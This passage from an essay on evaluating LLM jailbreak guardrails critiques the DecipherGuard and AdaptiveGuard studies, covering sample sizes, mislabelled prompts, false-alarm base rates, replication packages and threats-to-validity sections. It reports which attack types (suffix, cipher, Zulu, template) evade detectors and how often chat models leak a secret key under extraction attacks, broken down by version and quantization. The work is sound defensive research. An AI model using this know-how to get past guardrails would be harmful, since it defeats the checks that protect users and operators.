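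Adding more requests would not help much, as an experiment in *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) shows. The researchers tested MTK, a detector that reads a chat model's internal signals, on a published set of 500 prompts from one suffix-based attack. All 500 contained the same request with different suffixes. The researchers then used the same attack to build 850 prompts, each with a different request.

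| Chat model | Detected, one request | Detected, 850 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 11.4% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.6% | 1.8% |

Changing the request made almost no difference. Prompts from this attack also received such similar scores that a small change in the threshold affected nearly all of them. On Llama 2, allowing a false alarm rate of 7.6% instead of 5.4% raised detection from 11.4% to 100%.

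A researcher with a fixed budget may therefore learn more from extra attacks than from extra requests. The 18,790 attack prompts in the DecipherGuard study could have covered 40 attacks with about 470 requests each. If the spread between attacks stayed the same, the margin would fall from ±5.3 to about ±2.4 points.

### What the harmful prompts contain

A larger sample does not correct wrong labels. Besides the dubious requests about political activities, Chu and colleagues' list includes a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that, without any attack, chatbots answered 31% to 52% of the list, depending on the model, and up to 94% in some categories. Rates that high may mean many of the requests were harmless. AdvBench, one of DecipherGuard's four benchmarks, has a milder version of this problem because it includes questions about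 drugs that are illegal only in some countries.

Wrong labels make a perfect DSR undesirable. Suppose 10 of every 100 prompts labeled harmful are harmless. An ideal guardrail would block the other 90, for a DSR of 90%. A guardrail that blocks 94 must be blocking at least four harmless prompts, which the study counts as successes. Fine-tuning on the same labels would teach the guardrail to make these errors.

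A large dataset is less varied than its size suggests when its prompts repeat similar wording. HarmfulQA's 1,920 prompts include 20 that ask how to use cultural studies for harm. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measured how similar prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench are to each other and to 9,089 real chatbot queries. On two measures, the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Harmful prompts should differ from ordinary ones, so this does not show that the benchmarks are unlike real attacks. Testing whether they are would require a large public collection of real attack traffic, and Kaur knows of none.

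Machine-written prompts can favour a guardrail from the same family as the model that wrote them. In an early run of BELLS-O, a small Mistral model detected about 97% of harmful prompts, well ahead of every other system, but a different Mistral model had written some of the prompts. After Waibl and colleagues had another model paraphrase the Mistral-written prompts, the small model's score fell to 94%, while the other systems' scores barely moved. Three of DecipherGuard's four benchmarks are also machine-generated.

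Together, these differences in content can matter more than the choice of guardrail. Waibl and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard 8B detected 94.9% of the plain harmful prompts in their new dataset, but it classified only 33.8% of Young's new prompts correctly. Young's set had 145 prompts, which gives a margin of error of about eight points, so chance cannot explain the gap. Waibl and colleagues kept only unambiguous requests and counted the guardrail's "controversial" verdict as a block, so the lower score on Young's prompts may reflect harder prompts as well as unfamiliar ones.

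Most public datasets also contain only short, single messages in English. Beyer and colleagues cite evidence that safety training in one language does not fully carry over to others. However, researchers need speakers of each language to write good tests. DecipherGuard's Zulu prompts are translations of English requests, so they do not show how DecipherGuard would handle requests that Zulu speakers wrote themselves.

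Results also become outdated. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes a detector for jailbreaks in a changing stream of prompts. With false alarms strictly limited, a version trained only on the first month caught about 96% to 98% of attacks, while versions retrained weekly caught more than 99.6%, even when they learned from their own predictions instead of true labels. The version that wasn't retrained therefore missed roughly ten times as many attacks. Comparisons between guardrails also become outdated as new versions are released. DecipherGuard's best baseline was Llama Guard 3, and BELLS-O already includes Llama Guard 4.

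### How hard the safe prompts are

DecipherGuard's FAR of 1.12% has an interval of roughly 0.7% to 1.7% from sampling error alone. The larger uncertainty is whether plain-English instructions resemble the messages customers send.

Harder safe prompts can raise a FAR many times. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the questions in one chemistry test and 26.05% in a harder one. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) reports tests of a guardrail that reads text and images. The published differences imply that it blocked 11% to 14% of ordinary harmless inputs and 76% to 81% of harmless inputs chosen to look dangerous.

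BELLS-O tests detectors on harmless requests inside jailbreak wrappers, which DecipherGuard does not do. The median FAR was 50.4% for five specialised detectors and 14.2% for general-purpose language models instructed to detect harm. One commercial detector, Lakera Guard, caught 95.3% of the attacks but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests. These detectors differ from Llama Guard, so the figures do not predict DecipherGuard's FAR, but they show that it could be high on such requests.

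Real users also write differently from people who compose instructions for a dataset. Tehabsim and colleagues set detectors' thresholds for a FAR of 5% on Dolly, a collection of instructions much like Alpaca, then tested the detectors on ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot prompts. MTK's FAR rose to between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the chat model. On WildChat, which also contains real prompts, the FAR exceeded 5% for 19 of 20 combinations of detector and chat model. They set each threshold on only 200 Dolly prompts, but chance explains only part of the excess. Resetting MTK's threshold on ToxicChat brought its FAR back to about 5% on Llama 2, but its average detection rate fell from 96.5% to 57.0%.

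A good set of safe prompts therefore needs ordinary messages, harmless messages that look dangerous, and harmless messages in other languages and disguises, with a separate FAR for each. The difficult prompts must still be clearly harmless. Beyer and colleagues contrast a question about stabbing a balloon with a request for a sample phishing email "to understand the warning signs better". A guardrail that blocks the phishing request may be following its developer's policy.

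### False alarms when attacks are rare

About nine in ten prompts in the DecipherGuard test are attacks. Attacks on a customer-service chatbot are probably rare, so false alarms may far outnumber them among blocked messages. In 2000, Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection systems. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that researchers still underestimate how low a false alarm rate needs to be.

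Suppose that one message in 1,000 is an attack and the rest are safe. Out of a million messages, 1,000 are attacks, and DecipherGuard blocks about 940 of them. It also blocks 1.12% of the 999,000 safe messages, or about 11,190. If b is the share of messages that are attacks, then

share of blocks that are attacks = (DSR × b) / (DSR × b + FAR × (1 − b))

With b = 0.001, this is 940 / (940 + 11,190), or about 8%. The table repeats the calculation for other values of b.

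| Attacks among all messages | DecipherGuard | Llama Guard, untuned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 90% | 98% |
| 1 in 100 | 46% | 82% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 31% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8% | 4% |

If one message in 1,000 is an attack, DecipherGuard stops about 364 more attacks per million messages than Llama Guard but also blocks about 9,890 more safe messages, or about 27 extra false alarms for each extra attack stopped. This may be worthwhile if a false alarm only makes a customer rephrase a question, but it is much harder to justify if each block suspends an account or sends the message to a human reviewer. *PromptShield* (2025) takes a stricter view of another detector and doubts that any provider would want to block 3% of harmless use.

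DecipherGuard's FAR would have to fall to about 0.09% for half of its blocks to be attacks at this base rate. A set of 2,000 safe prompts is too small to confirm a rate that low. By Kaur's calculation for rare events, showing with 95% confidence that a rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts with no errors, and more if any errors occur.

A small group of customers can also account for a large share of the false alarms. If 2% of safe messages were in languages that triggered a FAR of 50%, and the rest kept the FAR of 1.12%, the overall FAR would be 2.1%, and that 2% of messages would produce nearly half of the false alarms. These rates are invented, but researchers could not rule them out with a test set of plain English.

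### Working with private company data

A company's own logs are the best source of safe messages, but privacy rules may prevent researchers from using or sharing them, as happened with Transurban's data. Running the DecipherGuard prototype on real messages would have raised another privacy problem, because it sends suspected Zulu text to Google's translation service. Yang and colleagues recommend a local translation model for deployment, though switching to one might slightly change the results.

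Public collections can stand in for some of the missing data. ToxicChat and WildChat contain real chatbot prompts, and Tehabsim and colleagues found that thresholds transferred better between these two than from Dolly to either. But ToxicChat and WildChat users were not asking about toll accounts, and software assigned WildChat's "harmless" labels. Public jailbreak collections can represent the attacks that people have shared online, but they don't measure how often attacks reach a particular company.

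A company can run the test internally and publish only the totals. If attacks are rare, it can estimate the FAR without labelling every message. Staff would read the blocked messages, or a random sample of them, to estimate the number of false alarms, then divide that by the total number of messages, which is close to the number of safe ones.

The same logs are a poor source for measuring the DSR, so the company would still need constructed attacks. If one message in 1,000 is an attack, DecipherGuard would miss about six attacks in 100,000 messages, and a random sample of 1,000 unblocked messages would probably contain none of them.

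Developers can also release only part of their materials. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a guardrail in commercial use whose developers promise to release the benchmark, its labels and the rules for permitted requests. They withhold the exact production prompt for security and commercial reasons. Once these materials are released, others can test different guardrails on the same examples, but they cannot fully reproduce the company's result.

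### Stating which population the test covered

Before collecting data, researchers should write down the claim they want to make and what has to vary to support it. To claim that a result holds for new requests or new attacks, they need to test many of them. They should also base the number of safe prompts on the change in FAR they need to detect. Kaur's figures imply that detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,700 prompts per system, if each system gets its own prompts and the test should detect the drop 80% of the time.

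Researchers should then remove duplicates and have people check a random sample of labels against a written policy. If they use only part of a dataset, they should fix the selection rule in advance and publish the list of selected items. The paper should report the number of prompts, requests and attacks separately, with an interval that accounts for clustering. It should also state what each interval covers, since no calculation from known attacks can measure the risk from an unknown one.

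The description of the tested population should then list what was absent from it. For DecipherGuard, it might look like this:

| | Tested | Untested |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 1,879 English requests from four public benchmarks | Requests by speakers of other languages, and requests specific to toll accounts |
| Attacks | Ten fixed attacks, all present in training | New attacks, and attacks that adapt to the guardrail |
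| Safe messages | 2,000 plain-English instructions | Real customer messages, other languages, and harmless text in disguise |
| Setting | Single messages to the guardrail alone | Longer conversations, and chatbots that act on accounts |
| Frequency of attacks | About nine in ten prompts | The rate on a working service |

For each untested entry, researchers should say whether they expect the DSR or FAR to rise or fall, and why. For example, disguised harmless text would probably raise DecipherGuard's FAR, because all the disguised text in its fine-tuning data was unsafe. A company can use these predictions to decide what to test first on its own messages.

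## Releasing a replication package and stating the threats

A replication package contains the code, data, settings and records that others need to rerun a study. Yang and colleagues published one for DecipherGuard with their dataset, trained models and settings. A company can use the models to test the guardrail on its own messages, and researchers who doubt the 94.05% can examine the data behind it.

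Outsiders can rerun a study with the same materials to check whether the published numbers follow from them, or repeat it with new prompts, attacks or software to check whether the finding depends on the original materials. A study can pass the first check and still be invalid. If someone reran the DecipherGuard experiment from the original files, the same requests would appear in both the training and test data, every safe prompt would still be in plain English, and the DSR would again be close to 94%. New prompts would not remove the overlap if the researchers split them at random in the same way.

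Researchers use Defects4J, a well-known collection of 835 bugs from 17 open-source Java projects, to compare programs that repair code automatically. An earlier study had reproduced every bug, meaning that the code compiled and the expected test failed. *Reproducible Automated Program Repair Is Hard* (Krafczyk and Schmid, 2026) applied stricter checks, such as whether each test gives the same result alone as it does with the others, and found 180 bugs (21.6%) unsuitable for comparing repair programs. For another 59, deleting a single statement made every test pass, although the human programmer's fix did more than delete code, so a repair program could get credit for removing code instead of fixing it.

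### How often released packages work

Many packages fail even the first check. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (Heye, Kindermann and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by Olszewski and colleagues, who spent more than eight person-years checking 744 papers on AI in security from four leading conferences between 2013 and 2022.

| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Papers with a package | 298 of 744 (40%) |
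| Packages with setup instructions | 57% |
| Packages that ran | 46% |
| Packages that gave the published results | 20% |

If the last percentage refers to all 298 packages, Olszewski and colleagues reproduced the results of about 60 papers, or 8% of the total. The other papers may still be correct, since a missing software library or a dead download link can also stop a package from working.

Studies that use commercial language models are especially hard to reproduce. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) considered 69 such studies and found only five fit for a reproduction attempt. It reproduced two of those in part and none in full. Of 18 studies that at first seemed suitable, ten did not give the exact model version. At least four relied on models that the vendor had since retired.

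AI agents can do some of the work of checking replication packages. Heye and colleagues gave an agent each paper, its code and its instructions, and let it run commands and correct its own errors. It set up 28% of the packages that people had managed to run. Agents have improved since, so that share has probably risen. But as Heye and colleagues point out, rerunning code often doesn't reveal flaws in a study's design, such as an unrealistic share of attacks in the test data.

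### What a guardrail package should contain

Each item in a package helps outsiders find a different kind of mistake.

| Item | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Base prompts, attack prompts and labels, public or under controlled access | Harmless requests labelled harmful, or attack prompts that the software garbled |
| List of the prompts in each split | The same request in training and testing |
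| Seeds, with a note of what changed between runs | "Five runs" that only retest one trained model |
| Weights from every fine-tuning run | A released model that performs unusually well or badly |
| Settings, chat templates and software versions | A baseline run with the wrong template |
| Exact version of each guardrail, chatbot and judge | A difference caused by a model update |
| Verdict on every prompt in every run | An average that hides a weak run or a weak attack |
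| Scoring code | A counting rule that favours one system |

A list of the splits would clear up a discrepancy between two versions of the DecipherGuard paper. In an earlier version, Yang and colleagues wrote that they had fine-tuned on 5% of the attack prompts, or 940, instead of the usual 10%. In the current version they give 10%, yet both versions report the same DSR of 94.05% and training time of 58 minutes. One of the percentages is probably a mistake. The difference matters because about 61% of the test prompts would share a request with the fine-tuning data at 10%, compared with about 37% (1 − 0.95⁹) at 5%.

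The verdicts on individual prompts are perhaps the most useful item for their size. For DecipherGuard, they would fit in a table of 17,032 rows, one for each test prompt and safe prompt, with a column for each of the five runs. An outsider could use it to calculate the spread between runs, the effect of the shared requests, and the share of base prompts that get through in at least one disguise. The table could leave out the harmful text, because a number for the base prompt and the name of the attack would be enough.

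*Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* (Ghifiardi and Rachman, 2026) describes software that finds security flaws in code and uses a small language model to explain them. Ghifiardi and Rachman had reported that 57% of the explanations cited only evidence the model had been shown. When they later audited their work, they could not reproduce this figure because they had not kept the individual outputs, and the version of the code on record did not exist when the run began.

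They had kept individual results from two other runs, in which a shorter prompt appeared to raise the share of well-grounded explanations from 56% to 72%. These results showed that the model cited nothing in 8 of 80 explanations with the shorter prompt, and that the scoring rule left those eight out. Counting them as failures lowers the 72% to 65% (52 of 80).

Researchers who test guardrails face the same choice when a guardrail returns no verdict. Yang and colleagues dropped Perspective API from their main comparison because it does not process text in unsupported languages, including the encoded and Zulu prompts, but they still reported that it blocked 15.76% of all 18,790 attack prompts. They do not explain whether they counted the unprocessed prompts as misses, counted them as blocks or left them out. The scoring code and individual verdicts would show which.

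Records of the model version also have to cover the whole run. During one of Ghifiardi and Rachman's comparisons, the serving program automatically replaced the files of two models, so the later responses from each came from a different file than the earlier ones. The researchers had recorded each file's digest, a short code computed from its contents, only at the start. In future runs, they plan to record it before and after every request and exclude any response where it changed.

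### Papers that do not identify their models

*Chasing Shadows*, which Evertz and colleagues presented at a security conference in February 2026, also found that missing version details were the most common problem. It surveyed all 72 papers centred on language models from eight leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Two reviewers checked each paper for nine pitfalls.

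Every paper had at least one pitfall. The papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls that the reviewers found (41 of about 260). The table lists the six pitfalls that matter most for guardrail experiments and includes cases that the reviewers considered only partly or probably present.

| Pitfall | Papers affected | Papers that discussed it |
|---|---|---|
| Model not identified precisely | 62 | 0 |
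| Test data in the training data | 47 | 10 |
| Findings extended to untested models | 34 | 5 |
| One prompt wording for every model, or a poor one | 23 | 5 |
| Model relies on irrelevant features | 22 | 2 |
| Unchecked labels from a language model | 15 | 9 |

These counts measure how often studies were exposed to a problem, not how often their results were wrong. In 27 of the 47 leakage cases, the reviewers inferred the problem from circumstances, such as a test set that was public before the model's training ended. The reviewers also had to use judgement, and their average agreement was 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The problem in the first row is the hardest to excuse, because authors can usually identify a model in one line.

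To measure the effect of model version, Evertz and colleagues gave chat models a secret key, told them to keep it confidential, and made 1,000 attempts to extract it using 16 types of attack. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the key in 4.63% of attempts and the January 2024 version in 16.11%, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The smaller difference between two versions of GPT-4, which revealed it in 9.56% and 8.05% of attempts, could be due to chance.

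They also varied the numerical precision of open-weight models. Many people run quantized versions, which store each weight in fewer bits to save memory. The table shows how often attacks succeeded on versions from two sources, Ollama and TheBloke.

| Model | Source | 2-bit | 4-bit | 8-bit | Not quantized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | Ollama | 69.5% | 15.5% | 14.3% | 18.2% |
| CodeLlama 7B | TheBloke | 67.4% | 58.2% | 63.3% | 19.4% |
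| Llama 2 7B | Ollama | 1.6% | 4.0% | 5.7% | 6.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | TheBloke | 13.9% | 29.6% | 6.6% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ollama | 32.3% | 16.9% | 10.0% | 21.2% |

Evertz and colleagues observe that models with only two or three bits per weight seem more vulnerable, but the Ollama version of Llama 2 was safest at two bits. Two 4-bit versions of CodeLlama had success rates of 15.5% and 58.2%, so a paper should name the exact file rather than just the number of bits.

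Another of their experiments is closer to a guardrail's job of screening prompts than keeping a secret is. They tested how well several versions of GPT-4 detected hateful posts, using a method whose inventors had identified the model only as "GPT-4". The June 2023 version caught 82% of the hateful posts, while a January 2024 preview caught 41%. The preview also wrongly flagged fewer posts, because it applied a stricter definition of hate. If a guardrail's underlying model changed in this way, its DSR would halve even if the attacks stayed the same.

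In the DecipherGuard paper, Yang and colleagues say where they downloaded Llama Guard 3 8B, but not which revision of the files or what numerical precision they used.

### What a package cannot preserve

Some parts of an experiment are outside the researchers' control. Google can at any time change the online translator that DecipherGuard's prototype uses for Zulu, and OpenAI can change its moderation service. If a rerun gave a different DSR on the Zulu prompts, the DSR alone would not show whether the translator or the classifier caused the difference.

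Saved outputs solve part of this problem. If the package contained the translator's English text for the 1,503 Zulu test prompts, others could feed the same text to the classifier and check the 76.33%. If it contained OpenAI Moderation's original answers and their dates, others could recalculate its DSR, but they still could not test the old service on a new attack. A new run would measure the current service. A company choosing a guardrail today needs that measurement, but it would not confirm the published comparison.

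Publishing attack prompts can help attackers. The ten attacks in the DecipherGuard study were already public, so withholding the prompts would have protected little. A team that has discovered a new attack has a stronger reason to withhold it. The team can still publish the labels, splits and verdicts by prompt number, along with a cryptographic hash of each prompt. It can then share the text with vetted researchers, who can use the hashes to confirm that they received the prompts used in the study.

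People without access to the prompts could use the verdicts to check the arithmetic, the splits and the margins of error, but not whether the labels were right or the attacks worked. For example, the verdicts would not have shown the refusal messages that Zhang and colleagues found among their classical Chinese prompts. When authors withhold prompts, someone outside the team should therefore read a sample and publish what they find.

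### Whether threats sections are useful

The paper's section on threats to validity should cover the problems that a replication package cannot fix. Critics argue that many of these sections are a formality. Verdecchia, Engström and colleagues (2023) complain that authors list potential threats without relating them to their study. A typical example is the remark that results from one company may not apply to others, which is true of every study of one company.

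Lago, Runeson and colleagues (2024), in *Threats to Validity in Software Engineering*, tested this complaint on 91 papers that won distinguished-paper awards at the field's main conference between 2014 and 2023.

| Discussion of threats | Papers |
|---|---|
| In depth, about specific features of the study | 20 |
| Shallow, mostly general remarks | 51 |
| None | 20 |

Fifty-six of the papers described no steps to reduce the threats. Only eight discussed threats in the section on research design, the stage when there might still have been time to act on them. Later papers were no better than earlier ones.

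What counts as "shallow" is partly subjective. The four researchers practised on three papers together, then each read a quarter of the rest and discussed only the borderline cases. All four had also signed the 2023 critique, so they were testing a criticism they had already made. The simple counts, such as the 30 papers with no threats section, are less open to dispute.

Lago and colleagues suggest that incentives are partly to blame, since a reviewer may use an admitted threat as a reason to reject the paper. They ask reviewers not to punish honesty, and authors to write for people who will use the research instead of for reviewers.

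Researchers also disagree about how much evidence a threats section needs. *Evidence Tetris in the Pixelated World of Validity Threats* (2024) argues that authors should support the threats they report with evidence whenever possible, but acknowledges an opposing view that the section is a place to speculate about weaknesses that later research could examine. Requiring evidence for every threat could discourage authors from mentioning those they could not test. *Notes On Writing Effective Empirical Software Engineering Papers* (2025) offers a workable compromise in which authors state which threats remain and how likely each is to affect the result, and add existing evidence where they can.

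### Two statements from the same team

The DecipherGuard and AdaptiveGuard papers have many of the same authors, and their threats sections share a structure and several sentences. For example, both suggest that future work could explore other datasets and attacks. The sections differ in how specifically they describe what the experiments left out.

| Issue | AdaptiveGuard | DecipherGuard, current version |
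|---|---|---|
| More attack types | Would not change the main conclusions | The weakness of existing guardrails should extend to similar attacks; new kinds are untested |
| Harmless text in disguise | No mention | Untested, and might trigger the deciphering layer |
| Attacks that adapt to the guardrail | No mention | Effect unknown |
| Underlying model | GPT-2 may not represent larger models | Other model versions could change the result |

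In the AdaptiveGuard paper, Yang and colleagues write that more attack types "would not fundamentally alter the key conclusions", which are that the system can recognise complex attacks as unusual and then learn to block them efficiently while forgetting little. The only evidence they offer is their results on ten attacks.

The detector flagged about 95% of 1,050 attack prompts. When the researchers trained a single copy of the guardrail on one attack after another, using every available example, it reached a DSR of 100% on all ten. Testing only ten attacks cannot rule out exceptions among the rest. Even if the ten were a random sample and all of them supported the conclusions, as many as 26% of all attacks could still be exceptions, because a sample of ten would then include none of them about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

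The attacks also differed in how hard they were to learn. AdaptiveGuard needed two updates to reach its best DSR on some templates, but up to 38 on other attacks. In a version of the experiment that stopped training on each attack once the DSR reached 95%, the reported DSRs were 86% for the standard encoding, 92% for Zulu and 100% for the other eight. It is unclear why the first two ended below 95%. A log of each update would show whether the model never reached 95% on those attacks or reached it and later forgot.

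A more serious gap is that all ten attacks look unusual. They use templates, code, ciphers or Zulu, whereas the ordinary prompts in the training data were in natural language and under 100 characters. A short, persuasive English message might not look unusual to the detector, and AdaptiveGuard learns only from prompts the detector flags. The main test of learning could not reveal this because it used only the 992 attack prompts the detector had already caught. The researchers had also trained the detector on 17,176 jailbreak prompts from another collection, and they do not say whether that collection included any of the ten methods.

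The claim about more attack types is therefore plausible for attacks that look as strange as these ten, but the study provides no evidence that it holds for attacks that resemble ordinary messages.

An earlier version of the DecipherGuard paper made almost the same claim about a different conclusion, that jailbreak attacks weaken existing guardrails. That conclusion is safer because testing more attacks would not change the finding that these ten weakened the guardrails, though it could change the size of the measured drop. Llama Guard blocked 81.64% of the plain requests and about 76.6% of the template and code-based attacks, so a study without obfuscation attacks would have found a drop of about 5 percentage points instead of 24.

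In the current version, Yang and colleagues limit this expectation to attacks that work in similar ways. They also withdrew their earlier finding that the deciphering layer added 37.7 milliseconds to each check, an increase of 11%, and now leave measuring the delay to future work. They were probably right to withdraw it, because the figure was a median that allowed half a millisecond for handling Zulu, which is far too short for a call to an online translator. Only about 8% of the prompts were in Zulu, so the median reflected prompts that never reached the translator.

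The current statement is much more useful to a company than the old one, but it has gaps. It omits how much of DecipherGuard's lead comes from training on attacks that were not in the baselines' training data. Its admissions are also barely reflected in the rest of the paper. In their recommendations, Yang and colleagues tell companies that DecipherGuard keeps its defence strong "without inflating false alarms". But the FAR rises from 0.13% to 1.12% in their own results, and they warn in the threats section that harmless disguised messages might cause more false alarms.

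### Writing or judging a threats statement

A four-column table can make this kind of mismatch easier to see. It lists each threat, the test for it, the result, and how the claim should change. Three rows for DecipherGuard might read as follows.

| Threat | Test run | Result | Claim narrowed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guardrail may fail on attacks it did not train on | None; all ten attacks were in the training data | DSR of 76.33% to 98.74% on the three obfuscation attacks; no result for new attacks | "Blocks 94% of prompts from ten attacks it trained on" |
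| It may block harmless messages in disguise | 2,000 safe prompts, all in plain English | FAR of 1.12%; no result for disguised messages | "Rarely blocks plain-English instructions" |
| Chance may explain the deciphering layer's benefit after fine-tuning | Five runs, averaged | DSR of 94.05% with the layer and 92.31% without; spread not published | "Adds 18.58 points without fine-tuning; the benefit after fine-tuning is uncertain" |

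Authors can enter "None" in the second column for a threat they lacked the time or data to test, but the last column then has to exclude the untested case. They should fill in the first two columns while designing the experiment, when they can still replace "None" with a test. Here, the second row would have reminded them to apply the ten attacks to the 2,000 safe prompts.

Reviewers can compare the last column with the abstract. DecipherGuard's abstract describes "strong defence with low false alarms" and mentions the ten attack methods, but omits that the guardrail was trained on all ten and that every safe prompt was in plain English. A reviewer could ask for one sentence that adds both facts. This would take less work than a new experiment and would inform readers who don't reach the threats section.
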